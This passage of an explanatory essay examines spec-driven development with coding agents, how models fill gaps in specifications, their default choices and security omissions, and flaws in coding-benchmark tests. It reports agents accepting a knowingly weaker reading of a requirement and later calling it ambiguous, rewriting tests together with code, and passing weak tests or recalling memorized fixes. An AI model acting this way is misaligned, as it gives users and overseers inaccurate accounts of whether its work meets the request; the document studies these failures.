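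Tessl, then still in private testing, goes further. Each specification corresponds to one code file, which a build command generates with a comment at the top saying not to edit it. To change the behavior, a developer edits the specification and builds again. Böckeler calls this "spec-as-source". In a "spec-anchored" project, people maintain both the specification and the code, and in a "spec-first" project, they need the specification only until the agent finishes the task.

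In practice the agent usually drafts the specification and a person corrects it. Agarwal, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced*, interviewed 21 practitioners, eight of whom had built tools for spec-driven development, and examined 266 active public repositories. Tool makers generally want a specification to cover what the software should do and to leave implementation detail to other documents. Yet by the researchers' estimate, 77.6% of the specifications in the repositories include such detail. One team adds it wherever they expect the AI to do badly.

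Users review specifications less thoroughly than the tools' designers assume. Most of those interviewed read only part of a specification or had another model check it, and nearly all relied on agent-written tests to check the code. In the repositories, bots wrote 68.5% of the line-by-line comments on specifications, although people may read and discuss them elsewhere. If the same agent writes the specification, the code and the tests, it can repeat an initial misreading in all three.

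### Does the extra writing help?

Böckeler's own trial was discouraging. She gave Kiro a small bug, and it produced four user stories with 16 acceptance criteria. One story asked for the code to "handle edge cases gracefully", which lengthens the document without naming an edge case. With Spec Kit, she tried a moderate-sized feature that depended on existing code. The agent wrote notes describing that code's classes, then treated the notes as instructions and created the classes again. She never finished the feature, and thought she could have built it with ordinary AI-assisted coding in the time she spent reviewing documents. With Tessl, she got different code when she built twice from the same specification, though the results became more repeatable as she made the text more specific.

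This was one engineer's experience with early versions, and people who use the method regularly view it more favorably. Most of the practitioners Agarwal and colleagues interviewed found that agents worked more reliably from specifications, with less debugging and supervision. They used specifications mainly for large new features and skipped them for bugs and one-off scripts. *Engineering the Frontier Firm* (Orint and Hirning, 2026) describes the method's use in Microsoft's own IT organization, where teams report earlier agreement and less rework. However, Microsoft is describing its own success and offers no controlled comparison.

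Interviewees could not separate the benefit of specifications from the benefit of rapidly improving models over the same months. One team that had used the method for months wrote on Reddit, "We couldn't prove it improved the code".

Researchers haven't settled the question either. Agarwal and colleagues found a study of four projects, another of a course with 14 students, and two frameworks that their makers had tested on their own systems. The largest study covers 88,052 code submissions, but it identifies spec-driven work by signs such as a linked issue or design document rather than by the files these tools produce. *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow* (2026) mentions a trial that tested an addition to Spec Kit on 32 features. No large trial seems to have given the same agent the same tasks with and without a specification.

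The experiment by Akli and colleagues offers indirect support, since putting the missing condition back raises a strong model's score on HumanEval by almost ten points. Writing more therefore helps when the extra words supply the missing condition, but it is hard to know which words those are. Drafting can help with that too, because a wrong guess in a draft is easier to notice than a gap in one's own request. One interviewee reads each draft while asking, "is that what I want?" A client who saw "1 mile = 1.6 km" in a draft could object before any code existed.

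### Requirements that are present but not met

Even a specification with no gaps does not prevent the other failure in Tang and colleagues' sessions, in which the agent has the instruction and does something else. This failure is easy to confuse with a gap in the specification because both produce code that the user rejects. As with YAML, the specification is at fault only if it allows what the code does. If it already rules that out, it is not clear that a longer specification would help.

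Sometimes the agent overlooks a requirement. *Legacy System Modernization with Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that had to move an old business system to new technology, using the old code as its guide. It carried over the rules that the old code stated as explicit checks but missed others that were harder to see. It left out a query filter that limited results to records with a color number above zero. It also missed a rule that stopped users from deleting certain default codes, which depended on a value the old system loaded from its database at startup. The information was available in both cases, and the paper advises developers to state such rules outright.

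Wang and Zhang describe a stranger failure, which they call specification satisficing, after Herbert Simon's word for accepting an option that is good enough. In their definition, the agent considers a choice that meets the requirement as the task states it, commits to another that doesn't, and finds that other choice acceptable. It can accept that choice only by adding a premise that the task doesn't support.

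They sort these premises into four types and count how often two models reported each one across 113 tasks:

| Type of reason | What the agent concludes | GPT-5.6-Luna | DeepSeek V4 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended reinterpretation | The requirement can mean something else, which the code does satisfy | 36 | 77 |
| Narrowed scope | Some of the cases it covers will never come up | 22 | 95 |
| Lowered standard | A weaker version is good enough | 19 | 32 |
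| Perceived conflict | It clashes with another requirement and can give way | 13 | 23 |

The "preserving" example is an intended reinterpretation, in which an agent took the word to mean only that fields would still be present. The example comes from cattrs, a Python library that converts dictionaries into typed objects. The task was to let a conversion partly succeed, returning a `PartialResult` that records which fields worked and which failed. The `refine` method then repairs that result with new data. Suppose field a converted correctly to 1, fields b and c failed, and the new data contains a = 9 and b = 2. After `refine`, a should still be 1 and b should be 2.

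The agent, running on DeepSeek V4 Flash, first considered applying the new data only to the failed fields. In the version it had in mind, c would have lost its original error message, which the agent preferred to keep although the task doesn't ask for that. It decided to combine all of the old input with all of the new data, which in outline is

```
merged = {**old_input, **new_data}
```

When Python combines dictionaries this way, later values replace earlier ones, so a becomes 9. In its reasoning, the agent called the plan "arguably not 'preserving', but likely acceptable". The resulting code failed two tests, so the whole task counted as a failure. The compromise was unnecessary, since a later version passed every test. That version kept all of the old input and took new values only for the failed fields, which preserved both a and the error message for c.

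That later version came from Satisfix, a method by Wang and Zhang for revealing such decisions. Just before the agent starts writing code, it receives a message written as if from the project's maintainers, saying that they may revise the task description. They ask where the agent has concluded that a requirement could be handled differently, what it plans to do instead, and why. The agent then learns that the message was not from the maintainers and that the task has not changed. It has to list the alternatives to each reported choice and check them against the description before finishing the work.

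On DeepSWE, a benchmark of 113 long programming tasks, Satisfix raised the share that GPT-5.6-Luna solved at the first attempt from 44.25% to 50.22%, averaged over four runs. More familiar kinds of self-checking helped less. Asking the agent to criticize and revise its own work raised the share to 46.24%, at more than twice the cost of Satisfix, and asking it to check its output against a list of requirements made no difference. Wang and Zhang's explanation is that an agent that has already accepted a choice doesn't identify it as a mistake to report, whereas an adviser helping to revise the task has a reason to mention it.

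In a single run, asking the same question without the maintainers' story lowered the score to the level of the unaided agent, which fits that explanation. But the difference is seven tasks, and scores vary by about three points between runs. The method can also make results worse. On tasks where DeepSeek V4 Flash reconsidered three or more such choices, it solved 44.4%, compared with 54.2% without Satisfix.

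The agent in the cattrs example later reported that the requirement was ambiguous about overwriting good fields, which would put the fault in the specification. This is hard to accept because the agent had earlier remarked that the plan was "arguably not 'preserving'", so it had found the ordinary meaning and set it aside. The task's author could still have added that new data must never change a field that has already converted, which would probably have helped. But the author would have had to foresee this reinterpretation, and models tend to follow each requirement less reliably as a prompt includes more of them.

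### When the requirement changes

A longer specification also needs more upkeep. Once a project has prose, tests and code, the same decision exists in three places, and somebody has to update all three when it changes.

Eisele (2026), in *Spec-Driven Development*, worked through an example with a shopping-cart policy and IBM's coding assistant Bob. A limit in the design document changed from 30 days to 90, but the code kept the old limit and all the old tests still passed. Each requirement also had an ID linking it to the design and the tests, and every link was still intact. The links showed that the requirement had a test, but that test still reflected the 30-day limit.

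Suppose the limit is how long a shop keeps an abandoned cart. The old tests might be

```
assert cart_is_kept(days=29)
assert not cart_is_kept(days=31)
```

The new policy keeps a cart for 90 days, so the second line is now wrong. The tests are too strong, since they reject a correct program, and the outdated program still passes them. An agent that updated the code correctly would make a test fail, and might "fix" that by restoring the 30-day limit. With only the first line, the tests would instead be too weak, because they would pass with either limit.

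The AI can also change the tests along with the code. For *Tests as data*, Vaccari (2026) interviewed 26 Thoughtworks developers in early 2026. They didn't much trust their tests, even when they had reviewed them at the start, because the AI rewrote existing code and tests together as it added features. A passing test may then show only that the AI's code and tests agree with each other.

In the repositories that Agarwal and colleagues examined, 81.5% of specification files had never changed after their first commit. Much of this is archiving rather than neglect, because OpenSpec, the most common tool in their sample, creates a new document for each change and archives it afterwards. An agent or a new colleague may mistake an archived document for a description of the current system. A specification that names classes and files can also go out of date even when the requirement hasn't changed.

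One way to reduce drift is to keep fewer copies of each requirement. In *What I think so far about Spec Driven Development*, the developer who blogs as jeremydmiller (2026) favors executable specifications, which people can read as requirements and a computer can run as tests. jeremydmiller's company makes a tool for this, but the argument doesn't depend on the tool. If the requirement and the test share a single 30-day limit, changing it to 90 makes the test fail until the code matches. Vaccari similarly proposes putting the expected behavior in data tables, which are easier to protect from an agent than test code. These methods can specify a limit in days, but not a quality like "easy to maintain".

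Tessl's approach removes a copy in another way, by regenerating the code whenever the specification changes, so the code can't fall out of date because someone forgot to update it. But each regeneration can also change details the specification leaves out. For example, a user who changes the cart limit to 90 days could find that the carts also appear in a different order.

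## How do models fill in what the specification does not say?

When a model has to decide something the specification leaves open, such as the order of the shopping carts, it can only infer what the user would have wanted from the request, any accompanying files and conversation, and what it learned in training.

### Gap-filling as inference

One way to understand these decisions is to treat the model as weighing possible programs against each other. By Bayes' rule,

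P(program | specification) ∝ P(specification | program) × P(program)

The first factor on the right, the fit, is how likely someone who wanted this program would be to write this specification. The second is the prior, here meaning how common such programs are in the training data. A language model predicts text one piece at a time instead of doing this calculation, but training has much the same effect because it favors continuations that were common after similar text.

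Suppose that in the training data, 90% of the programs paired with "remove duplicates" keep one copy of each number, and 10% remove every number that repeats. The wording fits both programs equally well, so the probabilities stay at 0.9 and 0.1. A model that always picks the likelier program will keep one copy every time. If users want the two programs in the same proportions, one user in ten will get the wrong program, however many times they try again.

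Now the user adds that [1, 2, 3, 2, 4] should become [1, 3, 4]:

| Program | Prior | Fit with the example | Prior × fit | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep one copy | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Remove every repeated number | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 | 1 |

A single example reversed the model's choice. An example in which [1, 2, 3] stays [1, 2, 3] would not have changed it, because both programs return that output.

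The reversal is less certain if users sometimes make mistakes in their examples. Suppose 2% of the people who want one copy would write [1, 3, 4] by accident, and 98% of the people who want repeated numbers removed would write it correctly. Multiplying these rates by the priors of 0.9 and 0.1 gives 0.018 and 0.098, so the less common program has a probability of about 84%. If its prior had been 0.001 instead of 0.1, the example would have raised its probability to only about 5%. This may be one reason agents sometimes override a plain instruction that goes against a strong habit.

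Most requests leave more than one choice open. Someone who asks for a button that exports a club's members to a spreadsheet file may not mention the column separator, character encoding, date format, header row, row order, blank fields, former members, or who may press the button. If the model gets each of these eight choices right 90% of the time, independently of the others, it gets all eight right 43% of the time (0.9⁸). At 99% per choice, the figure is 92%. Real choices are rarely independent, however. If the project already has an export button for invoices and the model copies it, several of the choices are likely to be right or wrong together.

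### What models supply without being told

Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *What Prompts Don't Say*, measured how often models meet unstated requirements. They collected 60 plausible requirements, 20 each for explaining code, giving travel advice and writing product descriptions. Each prompt stated ten of its task's requirements and omitted the rest, and the selection varied between prompts. A script or another model checked the outputs against all 20. In a sample, the checking model's judgments matched a person's 95.6% of the time.

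Models met a requirement 22.6 percentage points less often, on average, when it was left out. But in 41.1% of cases, a model still met an unstated requirement at least 98% of the time. That share was highest for format requirements, such as opening with a summary (70.7%), and lowest for conditional requirements, such as warning travelers about weather that could affect their plans (22.9%).

Conditional requirements are also hard for a developer to discover by reading outputs. Yang and colleagues give the example of a requirement that applies to one input in five, which the model violates half the time. Only one output in ten shows the problem, so a developer has to read 29 outputs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

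Unstated requirements were also less stable. The researchers compared successive versions of GPT-4o and of Llama 3, an open model from Meta. After an update, 5.9% of unstated requirements got worse by more than 20%, nearly twice the rate for stated ones. Outputs from the August 2024 version of GPT-4o were 48% less likely to be easy to skim than those from the May version. A developer who depended on that quality could have lost it without changing the prompt.

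Models also follow each requirement less reliably when the prompt states many of them. They met a requirement 98.7% of the time when it was the only one in the prompt. With 19 in the prompt, the average fell to 85.0% for GPT-4o and 79.7% for Llama 3.3. Some requirements conflicted, such as keeping an explanation accessible to beginners and describing the code's error handling, but models also met others less often without any obvious conflict. Yang and colleagues therefore call it a mistake to state as many requirements as possible, and they built a tool that searches for the ones worth stating. On Llama 3.3, it improved results by 3.8% with prompts more than 40% shorter. Still, it is usually safer to state a requirement that matters, given the 22.6-point drop when it is left out.

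Nearly all the models in these experiments date from 2024, and the only task involving code was explaining it. In a smaller trial, an agent using an open Qwen model built websites under 25 coding rules. It followed 44% of the rules when the prompt listed them all, and 47% when a tool had shortened the prompt by 72%. Most of the rules in the full list evidently did little to help the agent.

### Common readings and unusual ones

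In a small test of code generation, *DevIntent* (Haing, Vidra and Setty, 2026) removed conditions from the descriptions of 49 problems from an extended version of HumanEval. Two newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1, received the shortened description and one test for each problem, and wrote five solutions to it. Tests hidden from the models then checked the missing conditions. More than 92% of solutions passed the visible test. Of the solutions that passed, an average of 54.5% per problem for Sonnet 4.6 and 63.5% for GPT-4.1 violated at least one missing condition.

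One problem originally required a function to return the sorted unique elements of a list, but the shortened description left out "sorted". In the visible test, the input [-2, 4, 4, 6, 6] had to give [-2, 4, 6], which a function would return whether it sorted the elements or kept their original order. Every solution that passed this test failed the hidden one, which used an unsorted list. The description of another problem, finding the prime factors of a number, also didn't say that they should be in ascending order. Every solution still passed, because the usual method finds the smallest factors first.

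The five solutions to a problem nearly always succeeded or failed together. With Sonnet 4.6, this happened on 45 of the 47 problems where it had a solution that passed the visible test. If the model had chosen the common reading 90% of the time, as in the duplicates example, five attempts would have agreed only 59% of the time. If all the problems were alike, the observed agreement would mean that the model chooses its default reading about 99% of the time. Generating the code again is therefore unlikely to reveal that another reading exists.

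The violation rates are harder to interpret, because some of the missing conditions were so strange that no programmer would guess them. One problem required sorting a list in ascending order if its first and last elements added up to an odd number, and in descending order otherwise. Another required swapping the case of each letter, or reversing the string if it had no letters. One person also decided the intent of each problem. The experiment is therefore better evidence that models miss unusual wishes than that they miss half of what ordinary users expect.

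### Remembering an earlier answer

Even if the two models had memorized the original HumanEval descriptions, they did not restore "sorted". In other cases, a model does fill a gap by reproducing from memory what someone else put there.

SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 tasks from open-source Python projects. The model receives a description of a problem and the code as it was before the fix, and hidden tests grade the result. One task comes from Django, a framework for building websites, and concerns forms that let people edit existing records without adding new ones. In the released version of Django, a developer can write:

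```
modelformset_factory(Author, fields=["name"], edit_only=True)
```

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a Django task whose hidden tests require the parameter `edit_only`, although the task description doesn't explicitly ask for it. The report says GPT-5.2 worked out the parameter from memory, writing as it solved the task, "There is also `edit_only` parameter maybe added around 4.1 or 4.2". Django did introduce the parameter in version 4.1, and GPT-5.2 had information from the release notes.

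This is knowledge of what Django's developers decided in one project, and it is useful to someone who needs code compatible with Django 4.1. But another team could want the same feature in its own framework and call the parameter `allow_new`, and remembering Django would not help GPT-5.2 guess that. For most new software, nobody has published the answer, so the model has nothing to remember. In terms of Bayes' rule, the prior is concentrated on one program because that program was in the training data, but its presence there is not evidence that the user wants it.

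An audit that found many faulty tests also found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks OpenAI considered almost impossible, including the Django task. To see how widespread the problem was, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models about the benchmark. GPT-5.2 reproduced the fix for another Django task, and Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from the original code word for word. Gemini 3 Flash gave details of a task's description and the exact code change from the task's ID alone. OpenAI chose these as clear examples, so they don't show how much of any model's score comes from memory, but a high score on old public tasks can overstate how well a model fills the gaps in new ones. OpenAI has stopped reporting its results on this benchmark.

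### Default languages and libraries

Remembering a particular solution is an extreme case. More often, a model has a general preference that it applies when nobody has specified otherwise.

In *A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages*, Twist, Harman and colleagues (2025) asked eight models to write the initial code for five projects that suit Python poorly, such as a trading platform that has to respond very fast. The models still used Python most often in 23 of the 40 combinations of model and project, and they never used Rust, a language designed for fast and memory-safe programs. A lack of knowledge does not fully explain these choices, because when the researchers asked the models to rank languages for each project, the top recommendation matched the language the model used most in only seven of the 40.

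The same models also overused NumPy, a library for numerical work, importing it in 192 of 305 tasks whose reference solutions did not use it. The prompts told the models to use an external library, which must have encouraged this, although Twist and colleagues saw similar preferences with other wordings. The models were older, none more recent than Claude 3.5 and GPT-4o-mini.

Ong and Vikati (2026), in *What Claude Code Actually Chooses*, tested newer models. They gave Claude Code requests that never named a tool, such as "add user authentication", on four small projects. Some choices were nearly unanimous, such as Stripe for payments (91% of the time) and GitHub Actions for running automated checks (94%). Their firm, Amplifying, which sells such measurements to companies that make developer tools, later repeated the requests with two newer models. *What Fable Actually Chooses* reports that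 the most common choice changed in six of 19 categories. Claude Fable 5 wrote its own code instead of using an existing product in 21.4% of its choices, up from 11% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Two models handled the request "add caching" differently for a site that lists jobs. A cache keeps copies of recent results so that the program doesn't have to produce them again. Sonnet 4.5 proposed keeping them for five minutes in Redis, a separate storage program. Fable 5 wrote a small cache in the site's own memory that kept results for 30 seconds by default. Both are reasonable for a small site. But if the owner later runs two copies of the program with Fable 5's version, each will keep its own cache, and two visitors may see different listings.

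Fable 5 explained its choice and wrote that the owner could switch to Redis once the site needed several processes. All 16 caches it wrote by hand came with a note about Redis. Users who read such a note can more easily object to the default.

### Default security

Security is a good test of how models fill gaps in a specification, because people take it for granted. *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) collects 186 features from real projects, each of which a human programmer had implemented with a security flaw. An agent has to build each feature from a description that doesn't mention the flaw. One set of tests then checks whether the feature works, and another checks whether it is secure.

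In one task, an agent had to write Django's function for checking a password. When an account has no usable password, the secure version does dummy work so that the reply takes about as long as usual. The agent's version returned immediately in that case. It gave the right answer, but an attacker could time the replies to learn which usernames exist.

The agent that produced the most working features used Claude 4 Sonnet. Luca Compagna of the security company Endor Labs has since run newer models on the benchmark. The table combines the original result with those in Compagna (2026), in *Fable 5.1 takes the top spot*, and Compagna (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra on Codex*:

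| Model | Works | Works and is secure | Secure share of working code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 57.0% | 11.8% | 21% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 60.3% | 19.6% | 33% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 67.6% | 20.1% | 30% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 73.7% | 32.4% | 44% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 82.1% | 34.1% | 42% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 87.2% | 37.4% | 43% |

The first row isn't fully comparable with the rest, because Compagna excludes tasks with overly strict tests and gives no credit for fixes that a model remembered from training. Counting those fixes would have raised some models' scores considerably, including Opus 5's from 32.4% to 46.4%.

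Newer models are clearly better, but more than half of their working features still contain the flaw. Fable 5.1 leads Opus 5 because it gets more features to work, and the secure share of its working code is no higher. These rates don't apply to code in general, because Zhao and colleagues chose features that human programmers had first built insecurely. Those programmers would score zero on the security tests.

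The agents' instructions also included a general reminder about security. When Zhao and colleagues went further and told Claude 4 Sonnet exactly which type of weakness to avoid in each task, the share of features that worked and were secure rose only from 11.8% to 15.1%, while the share that worked at all fell slightly. Most of that model's failures therefore came from a lack of skill or attention in acting on the information it had, not from missing information about what the user wanted.

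Veracode, another security company, uses a test closer to pure omission. In this test, described in its *Spring 2026 GenAI Code Security Update* (2026), a model completes a function from a comment that states only what the function should do. The function can be written securely or insecurely, and a scanner looks for known flaws. Veracode's *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026) gives an average pass rate of 56% over four years and more than 100 models, with no improvement over that time. The best of the 11 models added in summer 2026, GPT-5.5, reached 68%. The average may look flatter than Compagna's results because averaging so many models can hide progress among the strongest.

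Coding agents may consistently add some security protections and omit others when the prompt doesn't specify them. In Ong and Vikati's *The Security Decisions Claude Code and Codex Make* (2026), two agents built the same web application in 12 sessions, from prompts that described its features in detail but left most security choices open. The application blocked file names designed to reach outside the upload folder in every session, rejected very weak passwords in only three, and never limited repeated login attempts. Perhaps this is because safe file handling is part of writing an upload function, whereas a login limit is a separate feature that somebody has to think of adding. Some users might accept an application without a login limit, since a company may limit logins elsewhere in its network, but a user who puts the application straight onto the internet probably would not.

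### Where defaults come from

A model's defaults can come from the text it was trained on, from fine-tuning in which developers reward some kinds of answers over others, or from the project it is working in.

The project's influence is the easiest to demonstrate, because a researcher can change the project while keeping the model and the request the same. When Ong and Vikati asked where to deploy an application, Claude Code always chose the hosting service Vercel for their JavaScript web projects, but chose Railway 82% of the time for the Python project. Rewording a request usually made less difference than changing the project. Some of these results are trivial, such as choosing the FastAPI framework for a project that already uses it, but that is often the right default for the user.

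Evidence from established projects is consistent with this. Twist and Zhang (2025), in *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, examined 26,760 changes that agents proposed to existing code. Only 1.3% added a new library to the project, and the agents used a wider range of libraries than models did in earlier studies where they had no existing project to work in. The study doesn't compare the same task with and without a codebase, so differences between the tasks may explain part of this result.

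Frameworks also supply defaults. In the web application experiment, both agents passed at least 92% of the tests of stated requirements when they used FastAPI, but only about 75% on average with Next.js. Ong and Vikati attribute about half of that gap to checks that FastAPI provides automatically, which can make an agent look careful.

There is strong evidence that models learn particular facts from training data, but only weak evidence that their general preferences come from it. GPT-5.2 can only have learned about `edit_only` from text. A preference for Python is harder to trace, because companies seldom disclose what they train on. Twist and colleagues point out that Python has not historically been the most used language, so an even sample of public code should have produced a weaker preference. They suspect that companies select extra Python for training or encourage its use in fine-tuning,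 but they could not test either idea. Ong and Vikati also cannot tell whether Claude Code chooses a tool because it is good or because it is common in the training data.

The evidence that fine-tuning shapes these defaults is the most indirect. Redis has existed since 2009, so unfamiliarity can't explain why Fable 5 so often writes its own cache. Fable 5 and Opus 4.8, whose training data ends in the same month, agree 95% of the time on whether to use an existing product, but only 80% of the time on the exact tool. Amplifying concludes that a whole generation of models is inclined to write code itself. A change in fine-tuning could have caused this, but so could newer training text or greater skill, since a model that writes better code has less need of other people's. To separate these causes, somebody would have to fine-tune the same model in different ways and compare the defaults.

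### Relying on defaults

People also leave much to convention when they work with each other. A client who orders a contact form doesn't explain that the Tab key should move to the next field, and would find it tiresome to be asked. Defaults spare users of AI the same kind of explanation. Twist and colleagues note that popular libraries tend to be well maintained and that other programmers can read code that uses them. Many explicit instructions are redundant. Without being told, models reliably met 65.2% of the requirements that Yang and colleagues took from prompts already in use.

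A convention between people works because both sides know it. When a client leaves a detail out, the developer takes that to mean the usual thing, and the client has a fair idea of what that is. But someone who doesn't know a model's default hasn't chosen it by staying silent. The user who wants every repeated number removed may think "remove duplicates" already means that, and so see no reason to add an example. A stronger default serves the majority better, but it makes this user's mistake harder to discover because every attempt gives the same result.

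Human conventions also tend to change slowly, and a colleague who starts doing something differently can mention it, whereas a model update can change many defaults at once for everyone who uses the model. Yang and colleagues recommend that developers list every requirement they depend on, including those they leave out of the prompt, and check them all whenever the model or the prompt changes. This would catch a default that disappears, but the developer still has to think of the requirement and write it down, even if in a test instead of the prompt.

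## Can tests stand in for what the programmer wants?

With enough tests, a prompt might seem unnecessary. But a program can pass every test and still be useless on all other inputs.

Suppose a programmer wants repeated numbers removed entirely and writes tests for the lists [1, 2, 3, 2, 4], [5, 5] and [7]. This program passes all three:

```
answers = {(1, 2, 3, 2, 4): [1, 3, 4], (5, 5): [], (7,): [7]}

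def remove_duplicates(nums):
    return answers.get(tuple(nums), [])
```

The program looks up the three tested lists in a table and returns an empty list for anything else, so it turns [8, 9] into []. A fourth test, for [8, 9], would catch this program but not one with a fourth row in its table. A lookup table can pass any finite set of tests, as long as no two of them require different results for the same input. Tests can rule out such programs only by covering every possible input.

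Many different functions can pass the same tests. There are 2^32 different 32-bit numbers, so there are 2^(2^32) different functions that take one and return yes or no. Each test on a new input fixes one answer and halves the number of functions that remain. After 100 such tests, 2^(2^32 − 100) functions remain, a number with about 1.3 billion digits.

Programmers still have good reason to rely on tests, because they don't pick functions at random. If someone writes a short general rule for removing repeated numbers and it works on three varied lists, it is unlikely to fail on most others. In Bayesian terms, lookup tables have a very low prior probability, so the tests only have to distinguish between the few programs a person might plausibly write. This reasoning assumes that whoever wrote the code was trying to solve the problem. Passing the tests is much weaker evidence that the code is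 correct if it was written to pass them.

### Going beyond examples

Property-based testing catches the lookup table because the tool generates inputs that the program's author couldn't have listed. If it checks the two-part postcondition for the duplicates problem on random lists, the table fails almost at once. The properties can still be too weak, as that postcondition is.

Random tests can also miss bugs because of how the inputs are chosen. If the tool draws ten numbers from the whole 32-bit range, only about one list in 95 million will contain a repeat, and a function that returns every list unchanged will almost certainly pass. If it draws them from 1 to 20, 93% of the lists will contain a repeat. Livinskii, Babokin and Regehr (2020) describe the same problem in tools that generate random programs to test compilers, the software that translates source code into machine instructions.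 One such tool, Csmith, had apparently stopped finding bugs in two major compilers, GCC and LLVM, while other methods found many more. Its biases had kept it from ever exercising some parts of those compilers.

Mutation testing examines the tests instead of the program. A tool makes small deliberate changes to the code and reruns the tests each time. If they all still pass, they have left something open. Here is one line from a correct program, followed by an altered version:

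```
[v for v in nums if nums.count(v) == 1]
[v for v in nums if nums.count(v) != 2]
```

Both pass the three tests above. The second line goes wrong when a number occurs three times, so the programmer learns that the tests need a list like [5, 5, 5]. But mutation testing can only alter existing code, so there is no line to change if the program lacks a feature. And if the program keeps one copy of each number because the programmer or model misread the request, mutation testing will help the programmer write stricter tests for the wrong behavior.

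### Tests that reject correct programs

Coding benchmarks provide the best evidence of how well ordinary tests match what people asked for, because many people have had reason to check them. In SWE-bench Verified, the hidden tests come from the change that originally fixed each problem. Some fail before the fix and pass after it, while others pass both times and check that the fix didn't break anything else. The project's developers wrote these tests to check their own fix rather than to grade other people's.

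The task descriptions come from problem reports, which can leave out important details. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* gives an example from scikit-learn, a machine learning library. The report points out that a method ignores one of its parameters and ends by asking, "Is there anything I am missing?" An agent has to decide whether this is a bug, and the hidden test is written for only one answer.

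Engineers tried to remove unfair tasks when they selected the benchmark's 500 problems from 1,699 in 2024. For its February 2026 audit, OpenAI took 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six engineers reviewed each one. The engineers found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%). In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests enforced implementation details that a correct solution didn't need. In another 18.8%, the tests checked behavior that the description never mentioned. Because OpenAI chose problems that were hard for o3, the rate for the whole benchmark is surely lower. But those 82 problems alone make up 16.4% of the 500, and the 2024 review had passed all of them.

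One of them comes from Pylint, a tool that checks Python code and can also draw diagrams of its classes. A user wanted the diagrams to include the types that programmers had written in their code. The developers' fix added a helper function called `get_annotation`, and the hidden tests begin by importing it:

```
from pylint.pyreverse.utils import get_annotation, get_visibility, infer_node
```

The description doesn't include that name. If a model's code draws perfect diagrams but gives the helper a different name, the tests fail with an import error before checking any diagram. As with Django's `edit_only`, the model can pass only by guessing the name or having memorized it.

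Another faulty problem comes from SymPy, a mathematics library. Its function `nthroot_mod(a, n, p)` finds each number x whose nth power leaves the same remainder as a when divided by p. For a = 17 × 17, n = 5 and p = 17, one answer is 0, because both 0⁵ and 17 × 17 leave no remainder, but the function omitted it. The benchmark's description covers only this omission, but the developers had fixed two other reported issues in the same change, and the hidden tests check all three. Models often fixed the omission and still failed the tests.

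SymPy's developers wanted all three repairs, so those tests match what they wanted but not what the model was told. The Pylint tests are harder to defend, because a user who wants types in a diagram doesn't care what the helper is called.

After this audit OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and then examined that too. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 of its 731 public tasks for closer review. AI agents investigated them under a researcher's supervision and judged 200 to be broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Engineers, five to a task, put the number at 249, or 34.1%. The faults were mostly of four kinds:

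- Overly strict tests enforce a detail that the description leaves open, as in the Pylint problem.
- An underspecified prompt omits behavior that the tests check and that a model could not reasonably infer, as in the SymPy problem.
- Low-coverage tests check too little of the feature, so an incomplete change can pass.
- A misleading prompt points to the wrong behavior or contradicts the tests.

Low coverage makes a test suite too weak, and the other faults make it too strong for the request. One suite can easily be both:

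```
from listtools import drop_repeats
assert drop_repeats([1, 2, 3, 2, 4]) == [1, 3, 4]
```

These lines reject every correct function with a different name, but they accept a lookup table named `drop_repeats`. The engineers were more likely than the agents to mark several faults on the same task. The two reviews differed most on low coverage, which the engineers chose as the most common fault for 9.4% of the benchmark and the agents for 4.1%.

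Weak tests raise a model's score and overly strict ones lower it, so nobody can correct the total by adjusting it in one direction. The best score on SWE-bench Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. A model that scores 80.3% fails 144 tasks, so if 200 tasks are broken, it must have passed at least 56 of them. Those tasks may have had weak tests, or the model may have guessed well or remembered the original fix. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark.

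### Tests that accept incorrect programs

Someone has to review the solutions that pass the tests to find the incorrect ones. In *TESTJACK*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed 4,487 passing solutions.

Their system, TestJack, has an AI agent break each task description into separate requirements and read the code that passed. When the agent suspects that the code violates a requirement, it writes a new test. The test counts only if the benchmark's reference solution passes it and the code under review fails it. A second agent then checks the test against the description, without relying on the reference solution, and discards it if it tests for something the task doesn't require.

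TestJack refuted 1,545 of the successes, or 34.4%:

| Benchmark | Passing attempts | Refuted | Solved before audit | Solved after audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE | 2,848 | 43.5% | 45.7% | 25.8% |
| SkillsBench | 55 | 18.2% | 64.7% | 52.9% |
| SWE-Marathon | 28 | 53.6% | 35.4% | 16.5% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 805 | 7.6% | 80.5% | 74.4% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 751 | 29.2% | 51.4% | 36.4% |

DeepSWE accounts for most of the total, and without it the refuted share is 18.6%. DeepSWE's high rate is surprising because its tests were written from scratch to avoid the weaknesses of tests taken from old fixes. Perhaps its long tasks contain more requirements that a program can violate.

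One refuted solution, by GPT-5.6 Sol, was for a task to make the music server Navidrome keep track of the image files that belong to each album. The description explicitly required a new database column to store their locations, but the benchmark's only new check was that a folder scan finds `cover.jpg`. The solution finds the file but never creates the column, so it has nowhere to store the location. Navidrome already had tests that fail on this code, but the benchmark doesn't run them.

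Another solution by the same model comes close to a lookup table. Open Library, an online book catalog, needed a way to move readers' notes from one book record to another, leave conflicting notes untouched and count the conflicts. The hidden test has one conflict. The solution reports one conflict however many there are, and abandons the whole move instead of moving the notes that don't conflict. Yao and colleagues don't call this deliberate, because a reader might take the description's mention of recording "one failure" literally.

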